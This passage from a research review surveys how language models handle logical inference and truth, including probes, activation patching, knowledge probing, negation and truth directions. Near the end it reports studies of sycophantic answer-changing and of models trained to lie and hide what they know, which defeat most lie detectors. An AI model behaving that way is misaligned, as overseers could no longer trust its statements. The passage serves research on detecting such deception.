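*A Implies B* found that Mistral-7B and Gemma-2, which were trained on ordinary text, also solve such puzzles by working backward from the question. It tested this explanation with pairs of prompts. In one pair, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", A and D are true, and B is false. The first prompt asks about C and the second about E. Worked examples teach the model to begin its answer with the relevant fact, so the first letter should be A for the first prompt and D for the second.

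The researchers ran Gemma-2-9B on one prompt while fixing most of its attention heads at the values they had for the other. Only a chosen set of heads worked normally. They then measured how strongly the model preferred the right letter to the other one, as a share of its usual preference:

| Heads that worked normally | Preference for the right letter |
|---|---|
| None | −1.00 |
| All 13 heads in the explanation | 0.94 |
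| All except those that locate the rule | −0.97 |
| All except those that pass this information on | −0.40 |
| All except those that pick out the facts | 0.17 |
| All except those that choose the answer | −1.11 |

So thirteen heads were enough to restore 94% of the preference, and each of the four groups was essential. More specific interventions support the roles the researchers assign to the groups. For example, the researchers replaced some of the values that determine attention with values from a prompt that had the two rules in the opposite order. The order of the rules doesn't change the correct answer, but the replacement misled the model, and the heads that locate the rule had the strongest effect.

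There is therefore strong evidence that the models use intermediate results. But those intermediate results are about the search, such as which rule matters and which fact fits it. Each question needs only one rule, so the models never have to use one rule's conclusion in another. They also got 14% to 30% of the puzzles wrong, depending on the model, so they don't apply the rules reliably even in this one format.

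Details also differ between models. Gemma-2-27B has heads that respond to "and" and "or", and some of its heads that pick out facts affect the output directly rather than through the heads that choose the answer. Three-layer transformers trained only on these puzzles differed more. They started working out the answer before the question appeared, and part of the answer was decodable after the second layer. Results from small models trained on a single task, like the tree climber, may therefore not carry over to language models.

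### Derived facts become clearer in deeper models

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, studied longer chains of deduction. Their puzzles came from the two generators that Zhang and colleagues had used to show that BERT relied on statistical cues. The rules have one to three premises, and the training puzzles need up to six steps. A model either answers directly whether a queried letter follows or writes out a proof first.

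They changed the training in three ways to discourage shortcuts:

- They added near-copies of puzzles with the opposite answer. In the original random puzzles, the correlation between the number of rules and the answer was 0.28. In the combined data it was 0.02.
- They let every token in the puzzle receive information from every other token, including later ones.
- They trained each model to give direct answers and to write proofs for the same puzzles, but blocked attention between the two, so that the model couldn't copy one from the other.

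Training on proofs helped direct answers most in eight-layer models tested on the generator not used in training, where the average gain was 18.9 percentage points. The near-copies added 7.1 points in models that also learned from proofs but nothing in models that didn't. This suggests that removing the shortcuts is not enough if a model has no other way to learn the task.

The number of layers also affected accuracy. On five-step puzzles from the familiar generator, models with eight layers and hidden states of 256 numbers were right 98% of the time when every rule had one premise and 90% when every rule had three. On five-step puzzles from the other generator, they were right only 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When Vompa and Tammet increased the number of layers from 8 to 128, direct answers became about as accurate as answers after a written proof on puzzles of up to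 six steps, but writing the proof still worked better on longer ones.

Their probe looks for letters that follow from the premises but are not the subject of the question. It uses the part of the model that outputs "provable" or "unprovable", which normally reads only the last layer. To apply it to an earlier layer $\ell$, they look for the rotation $R$ that best turns that layer's hidden states into those of the last layer $L$:

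$$\min_{R}\; \lVert H^{(\ell)}R - H^{(L)} \rVert_F$$

Each row of $H$ is one hidden state, and the double bars with the subscript $F$ stand for the square root of the sum of squared differences. The researchers then apply the model's own output weights to every token in the puzzle and compare the results with those of a logic program. The F1 score rose with model depth, so derived facts were easier to read in the models that answered better.

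The probe is less likely than most to perform the deduction itself, because nobody trained it on the intermediate facts and its rotation depends only on how the hidden states are arranged. But the models had learned to write proofs that name those facts, which encouraged them to represent the facts internally. The result shows that this kind of training can produce such representations, but not whether training on final answers alone would. Vompa and Tammet did not intervene on the derived facts, so they show that the facts can be decoded, but not that the models use them.

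A model could also reach the right answer without representing these facts. Suppose A is true, the rules are A → B, B → C, C → D and D → E, and the question is whether E is true. A model that marks one new letter as true per layer needs four layers. Another model could finish in two rounds by first combining neighbouring rules into A → C and C → E, then combining those into A → E. It would never represent B or D as proven facts, so a probe for B would fail even though the model had reasoned correctly.

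Vompa and Tammet found signs of both methods in an eight-layer model. With one-premise rules, the model's answer to an *n*-step puzzle usually settled after about log₂ *n* layers, as expected if it combines rules. With three-premise rules, where combined rules quickly accumulate premises, the answer took about *n* layers to settle. They suspect the models mix the two methods, and they cannot fully explain why the models needed so many layers in practice.

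Ordinary training doesn't seem to teach this skill. Vompa and Tammet also tested open language models with about 30 billion weights. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, accuracy on one of the two kinds of puzzle dropped to about 50% once a puzzle needed two or more steps. Qwen3-30B got more than 90% right on both kinds when it wrote out its reasoning.

### When negation does not carry over

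A network that has learned a logical rule should be able to apply it in new combinations. In *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025) tested whether small transformers with about 1.8 million weights can do this. Although the title mentions probing, they examined only the networks' answers, not their hidden states. Each network received a formula with up to five variables, such as ¬a ∧ (b ∨ c), which means "not a, and b or c". It had to give values that make the formula true, for example a false and b true. After training on 800,000 formulas, ordinary transformers solved 94% of new ones.

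The researchers then trained new networks on data that lacked one combination of operators, such as "not" applied to an "or". Where they could, they replaced formulas with equivalent ones:

$$\neg(A \lor B) \equiv \neg A \land \neg B$$

The training data still included "not" and "or", and the correct answers stayed the same, so the test was not harder in any other way.

The transformers handled several new combinations well. For example, they could negate the variable b even if they had only seen the other four variables negated. But they failed when they had to negate an "and", an "or" or an "exclusive or" for the first time, even in the shortest formulas. For ¬(e ∧ b), an ordinary transformer answered that e and b were both true, which is the only combination that makes the formula false. Comparing its answers with and without the "not" showed that it often ignored the negation.

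Networks with other designs did better on some of these combinations. A transformer given each symbol's place in the formula's tree solved ¬(e ∧ b), as did a recurrent network and a graph network. None of the four designs solved ¬(a ∨ b) without seeing a negated "or" in training.

The answers fit the rules of logic on familiar combinations. But the failures are evidence against the strongest claim, because a network that applied negation as its own step would not need to relearn it for each operator. The transformers seem to have learned "not-and" and "not-or" as separate operations. Large language models have seen negation in far more contexts, so they may not have the same gaps. A high score on ordinary test formulas would not reveal such gaps in either kind of model.

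### Models that reason in hidden vectors

Before answering, some models run several reasoning steps that produce no text. At each step, they feed a hidden state back in as the next input instead of a token. CODI, a method from 2025, trains one model both to write out its reasoning and to use a fixed number of hidden vectors instead. When the model uses hidden vectors, training pushes its hidden state just before the answer towards the one it has after written reasoning.

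Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested a three-layer CODI model with six such vectors on a chain of calculations:

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

The last part means that only the remainder after division by 50 counts. For the inputs 7, 4 and 3, the intermediate value is 7 × 4 + 1 = 29. The next step gives 29 × 3 + 1 = 88, so the answer is 38. Probing tests whether the model represents 29 before it answers.

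When Liang and Pan applied the model's output step to the hidden states at the six vectors, the intermediate value had an average probability of 36% to 71%, and linear probes decoded it with near certainty. The last input, 3, could not be decoded there. It reached the answer directly through attention, and the model combined it with the intermediate value at the end.

Activation patching supports this account. Liang and Pan changed the second input, which corrupts the intermediate value, then restored single hidden states from the original run. Restoring the state after the second layer, at the position just before the six vectors, returned accuracy to 100%. Recovery was about 80% at the first vector and, in the earlier layers, about 70% at the second. It was zero at later vectors, even though a probe could still decode the value there. Copying in hidden states from problems with the same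 last input but a different intermediate value also changed the answer when done at the early positions. So for two-step problems, the model uses the intermediate value, but only at some of the positions where a probe can decode it.

In three-step problems, both intermediate values were decodable. In problems with four or more steps, only the last one or two were, even when the researchers gave the model up to 20 hidden vectors. One reason is that the answer depends mainly on the last few inputs, because multiplication modulo 50 often maps different earlier values to the same result. Multiplying by 10, for example, leaves only five possible results. A random multiplier from 1 to 49 merges some values in 29 of 49 cases, because it shares a factor with 50.

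This does not happen with a prime number such as 41, because multiplication always keeps different values apart. With prime numbers, accuracy dropped sharply and even the last intermediate value could no longer be decoded. This is weak evidence about how such models reason, because the model had largely failed to learn the task. But Liang and Pan found the same pattern in a task without arithmetic, where they could control how many steps merged values. So a model trained to imitate written steps may skip most of them when the task allows it.

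*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined larger models, with up to 8 billion weights, on problems such as school mathematics. The researchers trained a linear map from the hidden vectors to the model's hidden states after each written step. Cosine similarity to those states was 0.61 higher for the mapped vectors than for the unchanged ones. They conclude that the vectors are faithful, compressed versions of the written steps. The comparison is too weak to support this, because a map that always produced the average state for a written step could also beat the unchanged vectors. A map trained on vectors and states from mismatched problems would be a better baseline.

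Chang and colleagues' interventions suggest that the vectors have a limited effect. Removing all of them changed only 10.7% of answers, and removing all but the first changed 8.7%, although the researchers call the early vectors critical. Replacing the vectors with those from another problem changed 2.5% of answers, while replacing written reasoning changed 95%. Small edits to an early vector changed up to 24.1% of answers, but the researchers had chosen the direction of these edits to favour the correct answer. The edits show that the model is sensitive to the vector, but not that it normally relies on what the vector contains. At most, these experiments support the claim that the steps can be decoded, and they provide little evidence that the models use them.

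### Keeping track of a described world

Stories and instructions also imply facts that they don't state. For example, if a chest holds only a key and someone takes the key out, the chest is empty. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for such facts in BART and T5, two language models whose encoders read a text in both directions. They used texts from Alchemy, which describes beakers of coloured liquid and gives instructions to pour, mix or drain them, and from TextWorld, a text-based game with rooms and objects.

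The probe takes a statement such as "the first beaker has 2 green", represents it with the same language model, and compares it with the hidden states where the text introduces that beaker. It then labels the statement true, false or unknown. The table gives the percentage of objects, or pairs of objects, for which the probe labelled every statement correctly:

| Source of the hidden states or prediction | Alchemy | TextWorld |
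|---|---|---|
| BART | 75.0 | 95.2 |
| T5 | 75.5 | 96.9 |
| Randomly initialised model | 64.9 | 74.5 |
| Assuming that nothing changes | 62.7 | 74.1 |
| No language model | 32.4 | 81.8 |

The models therefore encode some changes, but in Alchemy they score only about 10 points above a random model. The probe got the whole state of the beakers right in 7.6% of cases for BART and 14.3% for T5. In TextWorld, it got the whole state right in 48.7% and 53.8% of cases. Li and colleagues also report that editing these hidden states changes the generated text in predictable ways. Their work supports the claim that the facts can be decoded from the hidden states, and gives some evidence that the models use them.

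Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt proposed *propositional probes* in 2024 to monitor what a language model represents about a described world by extracting it as logical statements. Such a probe has to identify which items belong together, for example which object is in which box. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), Tang, Zhao and colleagues count this work among studies of *binding* in texts where nothing changes. According to these studies, models mark related items with their place in the order of mention and use the mark to look them up later. Reading back facts that a text states outright can show that they are decodable, but not that the model has derived anything.

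Tang and colleagues used texts that describe the contents of seven boxes, then describe objects being added, removed or moved between boxes, and end with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". They trained linear probes on CodeLlama-13B's hidden state at the last token. One set of probes predicted where each object was, and another predicted only whether it was in the box named in the unfinished sentence.

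For objects that the text mentioned, the probes for all boxes stayed below 30% accuracy, compared with about 12% for guessing. The probes for the queried box reached nearly 90%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Other probes detected which objects the text had mentioned. So the last token encodes which objects were mentioned and what the queried box contains, but apparently not the full contents of all the boxes.

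The model might still apply the changes to the queried box one at a time, in successive layers. If so, probes should find the box's earlier contents in earlier layers. Tang and colleagues instead found that earlier and final contents were most decodable in about the same layers. They also failed to find updated box contents at the tokens that describe each change. They conclude that the model collects the relevant objects in parallel, only after it reaches the question.

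This is compatible with the results for BART and T5. In those encoders, a later instruction can change the hidden state at the first mention of a beaker. CodeLlama processes text only from left to right, so its hidden states for earlier tokens cannot reflect later events. The probing methods also differed. Li and colleagues probed the tokens of each object, while the probes for all boxes had to recover the state of every box from a single hidden state. These probes could have missed a representation that was spread over many tokens or stored in a non-linear form.

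Interventions on attention heads showed how the model handles individual changes. When an object goes into a box, the model looks it up in much the same way as objects from the opening description. When an object leaves a box, the model attaches a mark to it that makes it a less likely answer for every box, not just the one it left. Tang and colleagues predicted that this would cause certain mistakes, found them in the model's answers, and partly corrected them by cancelling the mark.

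These interventions show that the model uses the marks. They are also evidence against the claim that it carries out the changes step by step. It often gives the right answer, but its method fails in cases where updating each box in turn would succeed.

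## Asking for stored facts and testing whether they obey logic

Knowledge probing relies on facts the model has stored, such as where Dante was born, whereas the puzzles in the previous section supplied every premise in the prompt. Researchers have to establish which facts a model has stored before they can test whether its answers about them are logically consistent.

### From a fact to a cloze query

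Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, built LAMA from facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). A template for each relation turns the fact into a *cloze query*, a sentence with a missing word, here "Dante was born in ___". The model counts as knowing the fact if it fills in "Florence". The facts come from four sources:

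| Source | Content | Facts | Most common answer (%) | BERT-large (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | Places and dates of birth, places of death | 5,527 | 4.4 | 10.5 |
| T-REx | 41 relations from Wikidata | 34,039 | 22.0 | 32.3 |
| ConceptNet | Common sense, such as "Ravens can fly" | 11,458 | 4.8 | 19.2 |
| SQuAD | Quiz questions rewritten as statements | 305 | – | 17.4 |

The model ranks about 21,000 words by how likely each is to fill the gap. *Precision at k* is the share of facts for which the right word is among the first k, averaged within each relation and then across relations. If a query has several right answers, the scoring program removes all but the one being tested from the list before checking its rank. The table gives precision at one, and its fourth column shows the score for always giving a relation's most common answer.

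BERT-large was the best of six models. On T-REx, it came close to the 33.8% scored by a program that extracted facts from sentences known to state them. Its accuracy varied widely with the type of relation. It scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital, but 24.3% on relations in which both sides can have several partners, barely more than the 22.0% for always giving the same answer.

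Some of BERT's right answers were probably guesses. BERT did better when the answer was a common word in its training text, but how common the subject was made no such difference. Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021) add in *How to Query Language Models?* that BERT tends to treat people with Italian-sounding names as Italian, which helps with birthplaces even if it has stored nothing about the person.

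### How the wording hides or supplies an answer

Petroni and colleagues call their score a lower bound on the facts a model has stored, because a different sentence might have retrieved a fact that the template missed. For example, one template for a person's religion uses the phrase "is affiliated with the ___ religion". The word that fits the blank is "Islamic", but the answer key has "Islam".

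Adolphs and colleagues put other facts with the same relation before the query. Ten such examples, chosen for their similar subjects, raised BERT-large's score on T-REx from 32.5% to 44.8%, although they lowered it on Google-RE from 10.5% to 7.0%. The English village of Rodmarton shows what the examples do:

| Text before "Rodmarton is a ___" | BERT-large's top answers |
|---|---|
| None | farmer (3.9%), businessman (2.5%) |
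| "M.S.I. Airport is a airport." | town (16.9%), village (14.7%) |
| "Nantmor is a village." | village (75.5%), hamlet (16.0%) |

Adolphs and colleagues conclude from the second row that BERT knew what Rodmarton is. But BERT may have guessed, because the example suggests that the answer is a kind of place and "Rodmarton" sounds like an English one. In the third row, the prompt contains the answer. Similar subjects often share an answer, so a model can raise its score by copying from the prompt. The score is a lower bound only if the prompt reveals nothing about the answer.

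A prompt tuned automatically on known facts can reveal answers less visibly. It can encode the most common answer for each relation, and giving that answer every time scores 22% on T-REx. As with probes, repeating the test on a model with random weights shows how much the tuned prompt contributes by itself.

### What logic requires of the answers

Even a perfect LAMA score would not be evidence of reasoning. The model could store "Florence" as a single entry, like a row in the table network. Logic concerns how answers relate to each other. If p(S) is the probability a model gives to statement S, its answers should obey at least these rules:

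- **Negation:** p(not S) = 1 − p(S).
- **Paraphrase:** p(S) = p(S′) if S and S′ mean the same.
- **Entailment:** p(T) ≥ p(S) if T follows from S. So "Dante was born in Florence and died in Ravenna" can't be more probable than "Dante was born in Florence".

A model can obey all three and still be wrong about Dante, as long as it is wrong consistently.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rules of probability apply even if researchers ask each question in a separate conversation, because the answers still concern the same world. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 40% and rain with cold a probability of 60%. Someone betting on those probabilities would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the day is rainy and cold, and accept 40 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains. They would lose at least 20 cents whatever the weather,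 because whenever the ticket they bought pays out, so does the one they sold.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that passing such tests on pairs of statements does not make all of a model's answers coherent. For example, a model might give A, B and C a probability of 50% each and be certain that any two of them differ in truth value. Its answers about each pair are coherent, but its answers about all three are not, because at least two of any three statements must have the same truth value.

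### Negated and misprimed queries

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted "not" into LAMA's queries. BERT-large completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", giving it a probability of about 61% in the first case and 74% in the second. On T-REx, negating the query left BERT-large's top answer unchanged for 23% to 54% of queries, depending on the type of relation. For a version of ELMo trained on more text than the original, the figure reached 89%.

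These percentages probably understate the problem, because a small change in the order of the top candidates can produce a new first answer. For most relations, adding "not" to a query changed BERT-large's whole ranking of words only a little. In general, it changed the ranking less than asking about a different person or thing did.

In a second test, Kassner and Schütze put a misleading word before queries that BERT-large had answered correctly, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". They chose either a random word or a wrong answer that BERT had itself ranked highly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that BERT lost:

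| Queries | Random word | Likely wrong answer | The same, 20 sentences earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx, one-to-one | 12.7 | 30.1 | 28.1 |
| T-REx, many-to-one | 22.1 | 59.9 | 41.2 |
| ConceptNet | 52.1 | 82.9 | 70.6 |
| SQuAD | 33.3 | 68.6 | 60.8 |
| Google-RE, birthplaces | 11.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 |

A person would ignore the extra word, but BERT seems to have relied largely on which words tend to occur together. It had almost no other basis for its answers about birthplaces.

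BERT's design allows it to learn negation, but training it to fill in missing words did not teach it. Kassner and Schütze trained a new BERT on an artificial text with as many negative sentences as positive ones, in which something good, for example, was also not bad. The model learned about 90% of the sentences it saw but got only 20% of the held-back ones right. When they trained it further to label sentences true or false, it got every new sentence right.

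### Consistency in newer models

Researchers can ask a current chat model directly whether a statement is true, which removes the ambiguity of filling a gap. But a question such as "Is it not correct that ...?" invites a yes, so a model that tends to agree with its user would seem to fail at logic. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) therefore asks each question in matched forms, such as "Is it true that ...?" and "Is it false that ...?", so that the right answer switches between yes and no.

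Better models also seem to be more consistent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) asked models many questions about the same case and used all the answers to infer the probability each model assigned to an event. It then tested how well a model's single stated probability could replace this estimate in predicting the other answers. For the best models, the stated probability achieved more than 90% of the estimate's predictive performance. For weak models, it was a much poorer substitute, and the inferred probability was less coherently related to what the models did. This is good evidence that one underlying estimate guides many answers, but it concerns only behaviour, so it supports the weakest of the four claims.

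### Fitting a truth direction

Researchers can use probes to look for coherence inside the model. They take the hidden states at the last token of true and false statements, then use logistic regression or a difference of means to find a *truth direction*. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) fitted a probe to each attention head of a model and found that many of the probes did no better than chance. It also found a second truth direction, perpendicular to the first, that still separated true from false answers.

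Negation soon caused trouble here too. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed that two published kinds of truth probe failed on negated statements. *Truth is universal*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Bürger and colleagues, explained the failure with two directions:

$$h = \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

Here μ is the average hidden state for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. As a made-up example, let μ be zero, $t_G$ = (1, 0) and $t_P$ = (0, 2):

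| Statement | Hidden state | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia. | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia. | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France. | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

A difference of means fitted to the first two statements points along (1, 2). It classifies both of them correctly but misclassifies both negated statements. When fitted to all four, it points along (1, 0) and classifies them all correctly. Bürger and colleagues used a classifier built on this idea to separate simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

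The second number in the hidden state is the same for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". It reflects only the association between Paris and France, much as BERT linked birds with flying whether or not the sentence contained a "not". The first number combines this association with the negation through a form of exclusive or, which a linear probe cannot compute itself. So if a single linear probe classifies both affirmative and negated statements correctly, the network has already combined the fact with the "not".

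### Fitting a direction without labels

Labels record what people think is true, which may differ from what a model has stored. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which fits a direction in the model's activations without labels, using only the rule that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

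It writes each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", as in "Are cats mammals? Yes". The average hidden state of all the "yes" texts is subtracted from each of them, and likewise for the "no" texts, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. The probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no", and training minimises

$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

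The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from giving both texts 50%. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss is the same whichever end of the direction means "true", so the researchers tried both and kept the more accurate one.

Across ten data sets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. Burns and colleagues then tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. Most of the other models were not misled, so this evidence that a probe can find knowledge behind wrong answers comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

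### Negation, "and", "or" and entailment

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes did better than chance on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In a Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, probes barely separated true statements about animals from false ones (AUROC 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 in the trained model). Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

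The results also depend on which layer is probed. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC of almost 0 on negated statements, which means they almost always scored false ones as more likely to be true than true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of statement. At layer 12, the two directions in Bürger's formula accounted for about equal shares of the variation related to truth. Bao and colleagues used layers 12 and 13 for the two versions of this model, so the model's failures on two topics may partly reflect the choice of layer.

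The change across layers is good evidence of an intermediate step. Early layers encode whether the city and country belong together, and later layers encode whether the whole statement is true. The early probes separated true affirmative statements from false ones almost perfectly, so the early direction can't record only negation, though Poulis and colleagues describe it as mainly capturing whether a sentence is negated.

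Newer and larger models give similar results. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted Bürger's general direction to facts about cities, Spanish translations and the negations of both in Qwen3-32B. On other statements, the direction's AUROC was between 0.94 and 1.00 in all 15 models tested. At a threshold that gave 1% false positives, however, it found only half of the positive cases in a typical model.

Probes trained on single facts also worked on pairs joined by "and" or "or" in Llama-3.1-8B, though Bao and colleagues found "or" harder on three topics. This is weaker evidence of logic than success with negation, because a probe could succeed even if the hidden state contained only the number of true halves. True "and" statements have two true halves and false ones have at most one, while true "or" statements have at least one and false ones have none, so the count alone would give a perfect AUROC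 on each set. A better test would mix the two sets, because "Paris is in France" joined to a falsehood is false with "and" but true with "or", and the count is one in both cases.

Probes were worse at detecting whether a statement was true when checking it took more steps. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements reached an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57 on the five-city lists. Probes trained on sums with two operations stayed below 0.65 on sums with three. The researchers did not compare these scores with the models' answers, so the probes may have scored low because the models failed at the harder tasks. All four models had 9 billion weights or fewer.

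Starting the prompt with "Is the following correct?" also changed the truth direction for simple facts, making it almost perpendicular to the direction found without the question. Probes trained on two-step sums then transferred to simple facts with an AUROC of 0.96, but they transferred only weakly without an instruction. A model may evaluate some statements only when the prompt asks it to, just as the models in *A Implies B* did little until they reached the question.

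For entailment, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether a premise changes the probe's verdict on a later statement. If four children are playing in water, for example, then the children are wet. In Llama-2-7B, a logistic regression probe trained on science statements without premises gave the following average probabilities:

| What comes before the statement | Statement that follows | Statement that conflicts |
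|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The premise, called correct | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| The premise, called incorrect | 0.59 | 0.41 |

The probabilities moved in the right direction, but an irrelevant premise changed them about 90% as much as the relevant one did, and a string of random characters changed them slightly more than 100% as much. Training the probe with premises reduced these figures to 58% and 52%. The third row is harder to judge, because a model should stop relying on a premise the text calls incorrect if it accepts the text, but should ignore the label if it relies on its own knowledge.

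Schouten and colleagues also shifted Llama-2-13B's hidden states for correct premises towards "false". Statements that followed from the premise then became less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, and statements that conflicted with it became more probable. These opposite movements suggest that the model uses the premise's position along this direction to assess the next statement, because a shift that merely carried over from the premise should have moved both kinds of statement the same way. However, the researchers measured the effect with the same direction they had shifted, not with the model's answers.

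*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) looked for incoherence within a single text. Linear probes on Gemma 3 4B separated coherent from incoherent texts with 79% accuracy at layer 18, while classifiers given only words or letters performed at chance. The 79% is a rough estimate because there were only 85 texts.

### Truth, or something that goes with it

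A direction in a model's activations can respect negation and still not represent truth. It could instead track whether most people believe a statement, which also usually flips when the statement is negated. Levinstein and Herrmann argue on such grounds that logical consistency alone cannot identify what a model believes, even if models have beliefs.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved a stronger version for CCS. For any yes-or-no property of questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, a probe has a loss of exactly zero if it sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can do this or that training would find it, so they also ran experiments.

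Researchers randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of film reviews and applied CCS to the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many of them separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more natural version, the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice, and the probes predicted that instead of the tone of the review. Logistic regression with labels still worked well in all the experiments, so the hidden states still contained the right answer, but CCS had found a more prominent feature.

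The "Banana" result also weakens the argument from exclusive or. To satisfy the loss, the probe had to read a combination of the added word and the answer, which have no logical connection. A network can therefore combine features for no apparent purpose. A combination is better evidence of logic if it carries over to new topics, as the general truth direction does.

Typical speakers often believe common misconceptions, so questions about them are a useful test. On TruthfulQA, a set of such questions, Farquhar and colleagues found that unsupervised probes on Chinchilla did poorly with a standard prompt but better when the prompt included instructions to take questions literally and avoid common myths. The instructions should have made no difference if the probes detected only what the model had stored.

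In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) make the best recent case for a general truth direction. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics, and found that probes trained on any one of the five worked well on the others, so the probes probably hadn't just learned the vocabulary of one topic. But the true statements about fiction included "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which a typical speaker would assert even though Frodo never existed. Detecting what people would say in a given context would explain the probes' success on fiction at least as well as detecting literal truth would.

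The same probes nearly failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, in two situations designed to separate these explanations:

- **Flattery:** the model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert.
- **Inverted expectations:** the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie.

In the first situation, the claimed expert may have changed the model's assessment as well as its answer, in which case there was no lie to detect. In the second, a probe for literal truth should score close to 0, because the labels are reversed, and a probe for what the prompt calls for should score close to 1. A score near 0.5 fits neither kind of probe.

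A probe trained on all the situations together did well on each of them, and Ying and colleagues take this as proof that a general direction exists. They acknowledge that it may be only a sum of narrower directions. If one number in a hidden state tracked facts and another tracked flattery, a probe that added them could handle both, even though the model had no common representation of truth. Their interventions on Llama-3.1-8B support this possibility. Steering along most of the narrow directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along the general direction slightly reduced it.

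Lie detectors face their hardest test on models that have learned to hide what they know. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 such models and used their chains of thought to check what they believed. On 31 ordinary models prompted to lie, detectors worked better the more capable the model was. On the 13 trained models, every detector based on hidden states or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the chain of thought still did well, at 82% accuracy, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up there. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

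## Combining two stored facts without writing down the step

A language model can complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" by recalling that Stevie Wonder sang the song and then recalling his mother's name, Lula. Researchers call each lookup a *hop*, and Stevie Wonder is the *bridge entity* between the two. The model can also rely on word associations, because articles about Stevie Wonder tend to mention both his songs and his family. Two-hop questions test whether a model can use one stored fact to find another, which LAMA's cloze queries do not test. The model has to answer at once, without a chain of thought.

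### Looking for Stevie Wonder inside the model

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues looked for the two hops separately. They built 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "mother of song's singer", and ran them on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights.

For the first hop, they defined an *entity recall score*. They took the hidden state at the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and passed it through the model's own output step, as if that layer were the last one:

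$$\mathrm{EntRec}_\ell = \log\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)_{\text{Stevie}}$$

$W$ contains the model's output weights, norm is the rescaling that comes before them, and the subscript selects the probability of the first token of the bridge entity's name. This probe has no training step, so it cannot learn to make the inference itself.

They then compared the score with the score for a prompt that does not refer to Stevie Wonder. One version of this prompt changes the song, as in "the singer of 'Thriller'". Another changes the relation, as in "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". The second version keeps the song title, so a mere association between the song and its singer should affect its score as well as the original prompt's.

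For the second hop, they compared the model's predictions for the full prompt, $p_2$, with its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", $p_1$. The *consistency score* is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}H(p_2,p_1) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_1,p_2)$$

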